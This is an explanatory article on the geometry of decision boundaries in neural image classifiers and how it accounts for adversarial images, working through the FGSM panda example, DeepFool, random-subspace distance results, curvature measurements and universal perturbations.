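# Decision Boundaries and Adversarial Images: What the Geometric Explanation Predicts and Where It Falls Short

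## What a decision boundary is and what an adversarial image does

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "container ship". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier label it wrongly. Researchers first described this effect in neural networks more than a decade ago and have since found it in almost every application of such networks that they have attacked.

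A common explanation attributes adversarial images to the classifier's decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible pictures where its label changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists several other proposed causes: the nearly linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of very high-dimensional spaces, and a reliance on patterns that predict the label well but are easily disrupted. Part of the boundary explanation is true of any neural network classifier, so that part is not evidence for it over the other explanations.

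### From pixels to a label

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers. Networks that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, typically take in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. Each picture is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which researchers call pixel space. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, and most of the points look like static. CIFAR-10, a smaller test set with ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each.

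The network turns the point x into one raw score per class, called a logit. Write z_k for the logit of class k. A function called softmax then converts the C logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C))

The network's label is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and ship, and produces the logits 5, 3 and 1 for a photograph. Softmax gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the label is "cat" with a confidence of 86.7%. These are probabilities only in the sense that they are positive and add up to one, so a network with 87% confidence isn't necessarily right 87 times out of 100.

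If the photograph changes gradually so that the cat logit falls and the dog logit rises, the label switches where the two are equal. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) describes a classifier as dividing the input space into regions, each with one label, and defines the decision boundary as the set of points where regions with different labels meet. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss et al., 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of all x for which z_i(x) = z_j(x). The label changes there only if the two tied logits are the highest. If cat and dog tie at 2 while ship is at 6, the label is "ship" on both sides. So the decision boundary consists of the points at which the two highest logits are equal.

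Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so classes with equal logits also have equal probabilities. Two tied classes cannot each have more than half of the total probability, so the confidence at a boundary point is never above 50%. With logits of 4, 4 and 1, it is 48.8%.

The decision boundary does not determine how confident a network is away from the boundary. Multiplying the cat photograph's three logits by three, to get 15, 9 and 3, raises the confidence from 86.7% to 99.8%. Tripling the logits for every picture would leave the boundary where it was, because tied logits would stay tied. Paiton and colleagues remark that a classifier can be described entirely in terms of its decision boundaries, which is true of its labels but not of its confidence. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

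### How far away the boundary is

A linear classifier with two classes is the one case in which a short formula gives the distance. Its score is

s(x) = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, b is a constant, and w·x means: multiply each pixel value by its weight and add up the results. The score is the difference between the two logits. A positive score yields one label and a negative score the other, so the boundary is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0. The shortest distance from a picture x to that surface is

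|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

with ‖w‖ standing for the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

With weights w = (3, 4) and b = −4, the two-pixel picture x = (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1. The length of w is 5, so the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The shortest path to it runs in the direction opposite to w. Subtracting (0.12, 0.16) from the picture gives (0.48, 0.64), where the score is 1.44 + 2.56 − 4 = 0, and any further step in that direction changes the label. Other paths to the boundary are longer. Changing only the first pixel value, for example, requires lowering it by 1/3, or about 0.33. A move at right angles to w never reaches the boundary.

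The 0.2 is a distance in the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary length of a change. The other common norm is ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), the largest change to any one pixel value. In the example, lowering both values by 1/7 lowers the score by 3/7 + 4/7 = 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1/7, or about 0.14. The two norms can differ much more in high-dimensional spaces, so a claim that an image is "close" to the boundary means little unless its author names the norm. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ∞ size of only 0.03, but its ℓ2 length is about 1.7, longer than a change that takes a single value from 0 to 1.

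A deep network has no such formula, because its boundary bends and nobody can write it down. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that finding the smallest label-changing step exactly is intractable in general, so researchers approximate it with an attack, an algorithm that searches for such a step. If the attack succeeds, the distance to the boundary is at most the length of the step it found.

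### What an attack looks for

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r to an input x, chosen to make the classifier wrong, and x + r is the adversarial image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues distinguish two ways to define the search for r. In the first, the attacker looks for the smallest r, in some norm, that gives x + r a different label from x. The size of that r is the boundary distance. In the second, the attacker fixes a budget ε and looks, among all changes no larger than ε, for the one that most increases the loss, the measure of error that the network is trained to reduce. The first search ends just past the boundary, while the second can end well inside the wrong region because it uses the whole budget.

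Attacks also differ in which wrong labels count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the logit of any wrong class exceeds that of the correct class, so on ImageNet any of 999 wrong labels will do. A targeted attack succeeds only if the logit of one chosen wrong class exceeds all the others. Every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted criterion, so the smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted one.

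Researchers define a "small" change by convention. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which lets each value in the image change by at most eight or four steps, respectively, on the scale from 0 to 255. Researchers chose budgets of about this size because people can barely see such changes, if at all.

A network's robust accuracy for a given budget is the share of test images for which no change within that budget produces a wrong label. Researchers can't check every possible change, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this makes every published figure an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. There, a network with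 standard training classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.00% under attack. For every image the network had classified correctly, the attacks found a change of at most eight steps per value that crossed a decision boundary.

Defended networks do better, mostly through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images made against it. The highest scores listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) are 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes, with the same budget) and 62.12% on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 entry at the end of 2020 scored 65.87%. The newer scores may be disputed as records, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks other networks first on the same leaderboard, and Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024.

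Some of the remaining failures are mistakes the network makes even without an attack. The ImageNet network with 62.12% robust accuracy classifies only 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly, so about 21 percentage points of its 38% error rate under attack are ordinary mistakes, and the attack causes the other 17. On CIFAR-10, the figures are roughly 6 and 18 points.

### Crossing a boundary is true by definition

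Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and a slightly altered copy "dog". If we gradually blend the original into the copy, the cat logit minus the highest of the other logits starts out positive and ends negative. A neural network's logits vary continuously with the pixel values, so this difference has to pass through zero. Where it is zero, the two highest logits are equal, and the blended image is on the decision boundary.

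A decision boundary is where a classifier's label changes, so moving between any two images with different labels means crossing one. This is true whether the second image is adversarial, a photograph of a real dog, or a copy so blurred that a person would mislabel it too. No experiment could find an adversarial image that is reached without crossing a boundary. The rival accounts all accept that the crossing happens, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

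Appealing to the boundary explains something only if we also state where it lies and why it lies there. In the two-pixel example, the altered picture did cross the line w·x + b = 0, but reporting this explains nothing unless we can also explain why training would produce weights that put the line 0.2 away from an ordinary picture when it could have been 0.5. The reason might involve the shape of the boundary, the number of dimensions or the patterns in the training data, and measurements can contradict each of these claims.

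Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that a curved boundary is not in general easier to attack than a flat one, because ease of attack depends on the boundary's distance from the data. Anyone who attributes a model's vulnerability to the curvature of its boundary therefore still has to show that the curvature brings the boundary closer to the data.

### Four questions for any account

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that most networks still give an image the same label after random noise is added, unless the noise is very strong. The boundary is therefore far from ordinary images in a typical random direction, but very near in a few carefully chosen directions. An adequate account has to explain both facts for networks that classify ordinary test images well.

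Crossing a decision boundary explains why an adversarial image gets the wrong label, but not why the network is often highly confident in that label. At the boundary the confidence is at most 50%, and just beyond it the two leading classes are still almost tied. Yet networks give some adversarial images the wrong label with near certainty. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. High confidence is common in these systems anyway. Salvatore and colleagues report confidence of 95% or more for many standard networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 60% to 70% for robust ones on the test images they classify correctly.

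An adversarial image made for one network often transfers, meaning that another network trained on the same data also mislabels it. This needs explaining because each network has its own decision boundary, determined by its weights. If the boundaries ran close to the data by accident, differently in each network, there would be no particular reason for a step across one to cross another.

Adversarial images do not fool people. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues informally treat a person as a second classifier with its own decision boundaries. In these terms, an adversarial image crosses the network's boundary but not the human one, and an account of adversarial images has to explain why the two boundaries are in different places.

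Resistance to small perturbations does not by itself make a network's decision boundaries match people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the stronger adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two of the networks classified differently, for instance as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

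The near-50% figures are less damning than they look. Whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average has to be about half. The experiment could have shown that one network agreed with people much more often than the others, but it did not. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pictures selected to split robust networks are a hard test, and agreement on everyday photographs is surely higher, but people agreed with each other much more often on these same pictures.

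## The panda labelled as a gibbon

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) published the panda picture to demonstrate a fast new attack on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. GoogLeNet takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014), so it has 150,528 inputs.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows three pictures with GoogLeNet's label and confidence for each. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the perturbation pattern alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. The researchers then scaled the pattern down to 0.007 per input and added it to the photograph. The resulting image still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

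GoogLeNet classified the pattern alone as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. This is a weak preference, though an even spread over 1,000 classes would give each only 0.1%. Since "nematode" came first, "gibbon" got no more than 8.2%. For GoogLeNet, the pattern therefore doesn't work as a faint picture of a gibbon laid over a panda. It produces a confident "gibbon" only when added to the photograph for which the attack computed it.

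### The fast gradient sign formula

Goodfellow and colleagues named their attack the fast gradient sign method. It computes the perturbation η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

and the adversarial image is x + η. Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's weights, which the attack leaves alone. J is the loss. For a network with a softmax output it is usually −ln(p_y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For the panda this is −ln(0.577) = 0.55, and it would be zero if the network were completely certain of "panda".

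The gradient, ∇ₓ J, is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that input rose slightly and all the others stayed fixed. A single pass of backpropagation, which also computes the slopes used in training, produces the whole list. The sign function then replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1. Multiplying these values by ε sets the size of the step, so every input with a nonzero slope moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

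Ignoring the sizes of the gradient's components and keeping only their signs suits an ℓ∞ budget. The budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a tiny slope might as well change by the full amount allowed.

We can test the method on the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, which has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. The picture (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 1, and we assume that the positive label is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so both slopes of the loss are negative and the signs are (−1, −1). With ε = 0.1 the picture becomes (0.5, 0.7), the score drops to 0.3, and the label is still right. With ε = 0.2 it becomes (0.4, 0.6), the score is −0.4, and the label is wrong. The label changes at ε = 1/7, which is the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary that we found earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for this kind of classifier.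 In a deep network it is an approximation, because the slopes may change a short way from the original picture.

### Why a gibbon

The formula uses only the correct label, so the attack raises the loss on "panda" without targeting "gibbon" or any other class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that on ImageNet such attacks can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

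An attacker who wants a gibbon in particular can use the targeted form, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, sets beside the untargeted one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

The chosen wrong label t replaces y, and the minus sign makes the step lower the loss on t. Kurakin and colleagues used a multi-step version of this method to push images towards the class to which the network had assigned the lowest probability.

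The untargeted formula still favours some wrong labels over others. With the usual loss, the gradient works out as

∇ₓ J = Σ p_k · (∇ₓ z_k − ∇ₓ z_y)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k. Each wrong class pulls the picture in the direction that raises its own logit relative to the correct one, and the strength of the pull is its current probability. A class at 20% gets 200 times the weight of a class at 0.1%, so we should expect the winner to be a class that was already in contention.

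Measurements with other attacks fit this expectation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), 54.7% of 4,210 adversarial images made from photographs of primates ended up in another primate class, and about two-thirds landed in one of the five classes that the network ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. We don't know whether "gibbon" was among GoogLeNet's top five for the unaltered panda, because Goodfellow and colleagues give only the top label for each image.

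### How small a change of 0.007 is

The 0.007 is in the units of GoogLeNet's inputs, not the 0-to-1 units used for most attack budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, which is one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The whole scale must then be about 255 × 0.007 = 1.8 wide in the network's units. GoogLeNet also subtracts a mean from its inputs, but this doesn't change the differences between them. The panda perturbation is therefore one step, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

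In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow later described the change as smaller than that. According to the article, the researchers altered the network's 32-bit input, and the change was too small to affect the 8-bit version of the picture they published.

The two descriptions contradict each other. Adding a full step to a pixel value of 120 makes it 121, and an 8-bit file records the difference. For the 8-bit version to stay the same, each change would have to be less than half a step, so that rounding would remove it. Perhaps the caption's "smallest bit" was only a rough indication of size. The exact conversion would settle the question, but neither publication gives it.

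The size of the change, measured in steps of pixel value, matters to an attacker. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file preserves a one-step change, but rounding would erase a change of less than half a step, so the smaller change would work only for someone who can feed numbers directly into the network. The geometry is the same in both cases, because each input moved by 0.007 in the network's own units.

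Adversarial images in general don't depend on changes that an image file can't store. Kurakin and colleagues used whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and changed them by two or more. They also printed some of the altered images on an office printer and photographed the printouts with a phone, and their network still misclassified a large fraction of the photographs.

### From 57.7% to 99.3%

Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for measuring how far the network's output moved, because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. If p is the confidence in "gibbon", the log-odds of "gibbon" against all other classes are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and change at the same rate as the gibbon logit if the other logits stay fixed.

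GoogLeNet gave "panda" 57.7% for the original photograph, which left at most 42.3% for "gibbon". The log-odds of "gibbon" were therefore at most ln(0.423/0.577) = −0.31. For the adversarial image, they were ln(0.993/0.007) = 4.95. (The 0.007 is the probability left for the other classes and equals ε only by coincidence.) The log-odds rose by at least 5.26, so the odds of "gibbon" grew more than 190-fold.

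The step moved each of the 150,528 inputs by 0.007, a total of about 1,054 units. The log-odds of "gibbon" rose by at least 5.26, so the average rise was at least about 0.005 for each unit that an input moved in its chosen direction. This average covers all the inputs and the whole path from the photograph to the altered copy, and changes that lowered the log-odds count as negative.

Moving one input with a slope of 0.005 across its full range of about 1.8 would change the log-odds by only 0.009, and the odds by less than 1%. No single pixel value has to matter much for the model to label the panda a gibbon, because 150,528 very small contributions can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation from linearity on this effect.

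The contributions add up only if the signs are right. Suppose every slope had a size of 0.005 and each input moved up or down by 0.007 at random. Most of the contributions would cancel, and the log-odds would typically change by about 0.014, far too little to affect the label. Real slopes vary in size, but this simplified case shows how a network can classify an image correctly under random noise and still misclassify it under a chosen perturbation of the same size.

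The 0.005 is also a minimum, because the published figures don't include GoogLeNet's initial confidence in "gibbon". If that confidence was 0.1%, the log-odds rose by 11.86 from −6.91, and the average slope was about 0.011.

### Where the boundary was

Because the label changed, the nearest decision boundary is at most 0.007 from the photograph in the ℓ∞ norm and at most 0.007 × √150,528 ≈ 2.7 in the ℓ2 norm, both in GoogLeNet's units.

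The true distance to the decision boundary could be much smaller. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the fast gradient sign method is built for speed and does not produce the smallest possible perturbations. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing classifiers, includes a version of the method that searches for the smallest ε at which the label changes. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report that value for the panda, and we can't calculate it from the confidence percentages.

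The percentages leave a wide range for where the path crossed the boundary. If the log-odds of "gibbon" rose at a constant rate along the path, a starting confidence of 42.3% would put the 50% crossing about 6% of the way through the step, at an ε of 0.0004. A starting confidence of 0.1% would put it about 58% of the way through, at an ε of 0.004. These values of ε differ by a factor of ten, but both are consistent with everything in the published picture. In either case, a step in some other direction might have reached a boundary sooner. The final confidence of 99.3% doesn't narrow the range, because confidence doesn't measure distance to the boundary.

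The rate need not have been constant, either. The log-odds could have stayed almost level for most of the path and then risen sharply, or the label could have changed to a third class on the way. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits along such a path for a handwritten "4" from MNIST, a collection of digit images. Goodfellow's later article has a similar trace for a photograph of a car, but neither publication has one for the panda.

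We also can't tell from one panda how often the attack succeeds against GoogLeNet. The 2014 paper reports high error rates for other networks, such as 89.4% for one MNIST network, but that attack used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This changes every pixel value by about 64 steps out of 255, which people can easily see, although they can still read the digits.

Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a network of the same family as GoogLeNet. With an ε of only 2 out of 255, the share of images classified correctly fell by half. The panda was therefore not a rare case, but a single step of this size also fails on many images. Accuracy stayed at about the same level until ε reached 32. Attacks that took many small steps and recomputed the slopes after each one did considerably better at moderate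 values of ε. This suggests that many of the images that survived the single step had a boundary nearby in a direction that the first set of slopes did not reveal.

All the rival accounts can explain the panda result. A boundary that bends towards the photograph would produce the switch to "gibbon", and so would a nearly flat one that lies close by. If the cause is high dimension, almost any photograph should have a boundary nearby, including this one. If the cause is fragile features, the static contains patterns that GoogLeNet has learned to associate with gibbons, at least when they appear on top of a panda. To choose between these accounts, researchers need to measure something the accounts predict differently, such as the distance to the boundary in many directions, across many images.

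## How close the boundary lies and what shape it has

The strongest part of the boundary account is its claim that an ordinary image lies very close to a decision boundary in some directions and far from one in most others. Researchers have measured both distances. Because of their results, the areas across the boundary are now pictured as large regions with fairly smooth borders, rather than as tiny, scattered pockets.

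### Rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. They did this by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on that label. They report finding an adversarial image very close to the original for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

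Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes did. In one small network trained on MNIST, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every digit in the training set. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. In a separate comparison, noise of 1.0 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly.

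Szegedy and colleagues inferred that adversarial images occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They compared these images to the rational numbers, which are those we can write as fractions of whole numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly not rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Similarly, adversarial images might almost never turn up in a test set and still lie next to every test image. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often adversarial images occur.

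The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true of a neural network. The network's logits vary continuously, so if a wrong class has the highest logit at some point, it also has the highest logit in a small ball around that point. Every adversarial image is therefore surrounded by images with the same wrong label, whereas every interval of the number line contains irrational numbers as well as rational ones.

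Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised a different objection. They described a toy classifier of numbers that is wrong on the fractions. It is almost never wrong on a random number, yet every number has an adversarial example beside it. They asked why a deep network would learn such a strange rule and how the pockets would form. According to Tanay and Griffin, the 2013 paper suggested that the high non-linearity of deep networks made pockets possible. This is at most a partial answer, because it doesn't explain why training would produce pockets.

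Szegedy and colleagues correctly said in their 2013 proposal that random sampling rarely finds adversarial images. Later authors, including Paiton and colleagues, describe the proposal as saying that these images are isolated. Szegedy and colleagues did not use that word, and a region can be hard to hit at random without being small or isolated.

### Estimating the distance by repeated linearisation

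Studying the boundary's shape requires good estimates of where it is. DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, gets them by treating the network as linear and then correcting the error. At the current image, it computes the logits and their slopes. If the network were linear, the distance to the boundary with a wrong class k would be

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖

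where y is the original label. DeepFool computes this for the wrong classes, steps towards the nearest of these imagined flat boundaries, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. The length of the total change is its estimate of the boundary distance.

A two-pixel example shows how the correction works. Let the score be (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² − 1, with positive scores for the correct label, so that the wrong label applies inside a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 0). The picture (0, 0) is exactly 1 away from this circle. Its score is 3 and the slope there has size 4, so the first step is 3/4 = 0.75. At (0.75, 0) the score is 0.5625 and the slope has size 2.5, so the second step is 0.225. A third step of about 0.025 brings the total to about 0.9997, and a tiny extra push changes the label. If the score were linear, the first step would have reached the boundary.

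Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take the success of attacks guided by local slopes as evidence that the boundary near ordinary images is fairly smooth, because such a search would easily get stuck if the boundary were jagged. This is only weak evidence against pockets, since these attacks could miss a small pocket even closer to the image.

Lower bounds on the distance are much harder to get. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet network, can stretch the difference between two inputs. Their figures for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. They point out that a small factor would guarantee that there are no adversarial images nearby. One this large rules out almost nothing, but as they also note, it doesn't prove that such images exist.

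### Why random noise rarely crosses a flat boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how the distance to a nearly flat boundary depends on the directions in which an image may move. They start with the linear classifier with score w·x + b, for which the distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Suppose that the image may move only within a subspace S, a flat slice of pixel space with m dimensions. Only the part of w that lies in S then affects the score. If we write P_S w for this part, the distance to the boundary within S is

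|w·x + b| / ‖P_S w‖

which is ‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖ times the smallest distance. In the earlier two-pixel example, w was (3, 4). Changing only the first pixel leaves 3 of the total length of 5, so the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 5/3 = 1/3, as we found before.

If S is random, we can estimate the ratio. Choose d perpendicular axes for the whole space such that the first m of them span S. The squares of w's components along the d axes add up to ‖w‖². No axis is special, so each accounts for 1/d of the total on average, and the m axes of S account for m/d. The length of P_S w is therefore about √(m/d) times the length of w, and

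distance within S ≈ √(d/m) × smallest distance.

An ImageNet picture has d = 150,528. For a single random direction, m is 1 and the factor is √150,528, or about 388. For a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions, 1% of the total, the factor is only 10, so an attacker who can choose freely within that subspace needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest one in the full space.

For a single random direction, 388 is only a rough guide, because the distance to the boundary varies greatly between directions. If the component of w along a random line is close to zero, the line runs almost parallel to the boundary. For half of all random lines, the distance is more than about 575 times the smallest distance, and for one in ten it is more than 3,000 times. In a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions, this variation averages out. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the theorem of Fawzi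 and colleagues puts the distance within such a subspace at 9.2 to 11.0 times the smallest distance, with a probability of about 95%.

A change of length L spread evenly over 150,528 values moves each one by L/388. Random noise needs a length of about 388r to reach a flat boundary at distance r, so it moves each value by about r. Suppose r is 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An adversarial change of that length could move each value by only 0.0013, a third of one step out of 255. Random noise would have to move each value by about 0.5, half of the full range, which would ruin the picture. The MNIST figures fit this roughly. Those pictures have 784 pixels, so changes averaging 0.058 per pixel have a length of about 1.6. A flat boundary at that distance would require noise of about 1.6 per pixel, and noise of 1.0 per pixel was enough to cause errors on half of the digits.

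This also removes the main reason to believe in pockets. If the boundary is flat, the wrong label covers half of the space. Even so, a random change 100 times as long as the distance to the boundary would cross it only about once in 19,000 attempts, because so little of the change's length is in the direction of the boundary.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues also proved a version of the result for boundaries that bend gently, but its condition is strict. In a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 600 times the boundary distance, r. The radius must be this large because the shortest path to the boundary within the subspace is 10r long and runs mostly alongside the boundary, and the effect of a bend grows with the square of the length travelled. With a radius of 600r, the boundary shifts by only about r/12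 over that length. For a single random direction, the radius would have to be more than 750,000r.

Nobody has shown that real boundaries are that flat. Fawzi and colleagues found their measure of curvature too difficult to estimate, so they looked at two-dimensional cross-sections instead. In these, the boundary looked nearly straight except at the corners where the borders of two wrong classes met.

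They also tested the √(d/m) rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. They searched for the smallest label-changing step within random subspaces and compared its length with the prediction. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, with a hundredth of the dimensions, it was 1.04 times the prediction, or about 10.4 times the length of the smallest label-changing step in any direction. The rule works well in the range they tested, but they didn't test single random directions, for which the theory requires the boundary to be flattest.

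The network VGG-F labelled a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke" after random noise along a single direction, after a change within ten random dimensions, and after the smallest change the search could find. The random noise was plainly visible, and the ten-dimensional change was much fainter. Another demonstration used a change built entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. The image had about 228 times as many pixel values as there were dimensions to choose from, so the predicted size of the change was about 15 times (the square root of 228) that of the smallest one that would work. The altered image still looked the same as the original, but a network labelled it "pineapple".

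### Connected regions and a few curved directions

If adversarial images sat in separate pockets, no path through images labelled "puma" would connect an image wrongly given that label to a real puma. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. They took two images with the same label and checked whether the label held along the straight line between them. If it did not, they changed the midpoint just enough to restore the label and repeated the procedure on each half of the path.

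They ran this on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images with the same label, 1,000 pairs in which one image was adversarial, and 1,000 pairs in which one was random static that they had altered to get the label. In all 3,000 cases, they found a nearly straight path along which the label never changed. A random blend of two ordinary images kept the label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more images usually did not.

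The algorithm checked a sample of points along each path, so it could have missed a narrow gap. The tests also can't rule out small islands that contained none of the chosen images. But the adversarial images that an attack found lay in the same connected region as ordinary images of the wrong class, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets.

The same study measured the boundary's curvature. A surface can bend differently in different directions, as a saddle does. A boundary in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,071 perpendicular directions along its surface, each with its own curvature. Positive curvature means the boundary curves towards the image as we move sideways from the point nearest the image, negative curvature means it curves away, and zero means it is flat in that direction.

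Fawzi and colleagues calculated these curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Most values were close to zero. Of the rest, more were negative than positive, so on average the boundary curved away from the image. Such a boundary is even harder to reach with random noise than a flat one, because it gets farther away as the noise moves the image sideways.

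The strongly curved directions were similar from one image to the next. The researchers collected them from 100 training images and found that the boundary was also unusually curved in these directions near images they had not used. Noise added within the 200 most important shared directions changed many more labels than noise added at right angles to them.

Adversarial perturbations also lie partly in this subspace. On average, the part inside it had 64% of the perturbation's length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise. The square-root rule predicts the noise result, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. These results establish a partial link between curvature and vulnerability. Lengths at right angles combine as squares, so 64% of the length is only about 41% of the squared length, and more than half of a typical adversarial perturbation, by squared length, lies outside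 the 200 shared directions.

Fawzi and colleagues used the curvature to detect adversarial images. An adversarial image lies just across the boundary from the original, so a boundary that curves away from the original curves towards the adversarial image. Their detector estimates the average curvature from a sample of random directions and flags the image if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. It also correctly guessed the original label for 92% of adversarial images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

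The detector became less accurate when the researchers made the perturbations two or five times as long, because the image was then further from the part of the boundary it had crossed. The perturbations came from DeepFool, which stops as soon as the image crosses a boundary and is not designed to evade a detector. The results are therefore better evidence about the shape of the boundary than about security.

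### One perturbation for many images

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a network mislabel most images it is added to. An attacker computes it once, without knowing which images it will be used on. It must be at least as long as the distance from each image it fools to the decision boundary, but it can still be small.

Universal perturbations suggest that the nearest boundaries lie in similar directions for many images. If each image had its own pockets in unrelated places, a step into one image's pocket would not be expected to enter another's. As direct evidence, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the shortest paths to the boundary from different images are strongly correlated and together span only a small part of pixel space. They also report that universal perturbations lie mostly in the directions in which the boundary is curved for many images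 at once.

They also report that these directions are similar in different networks, which would explain why adversarial images often transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2013. They trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, scaled up the adversarial changes made for one network to 0.1 per pixel, and tested them on a network trained on the other half. Its error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

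The idea that the boundaries line up describes transfer better than pockets could, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks place their boundaries in the same way. The shape of one network's boundary can't explain that either. The explanation probably lies in the training data and general design that the networks share.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues have made the most detailed measurements so far. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that produced any wrong label, then repeatedly for the shortest such change at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50. To learn the boundary's shape between these directions, they located it along 100 random directions in the space that the perpendicular changes span.

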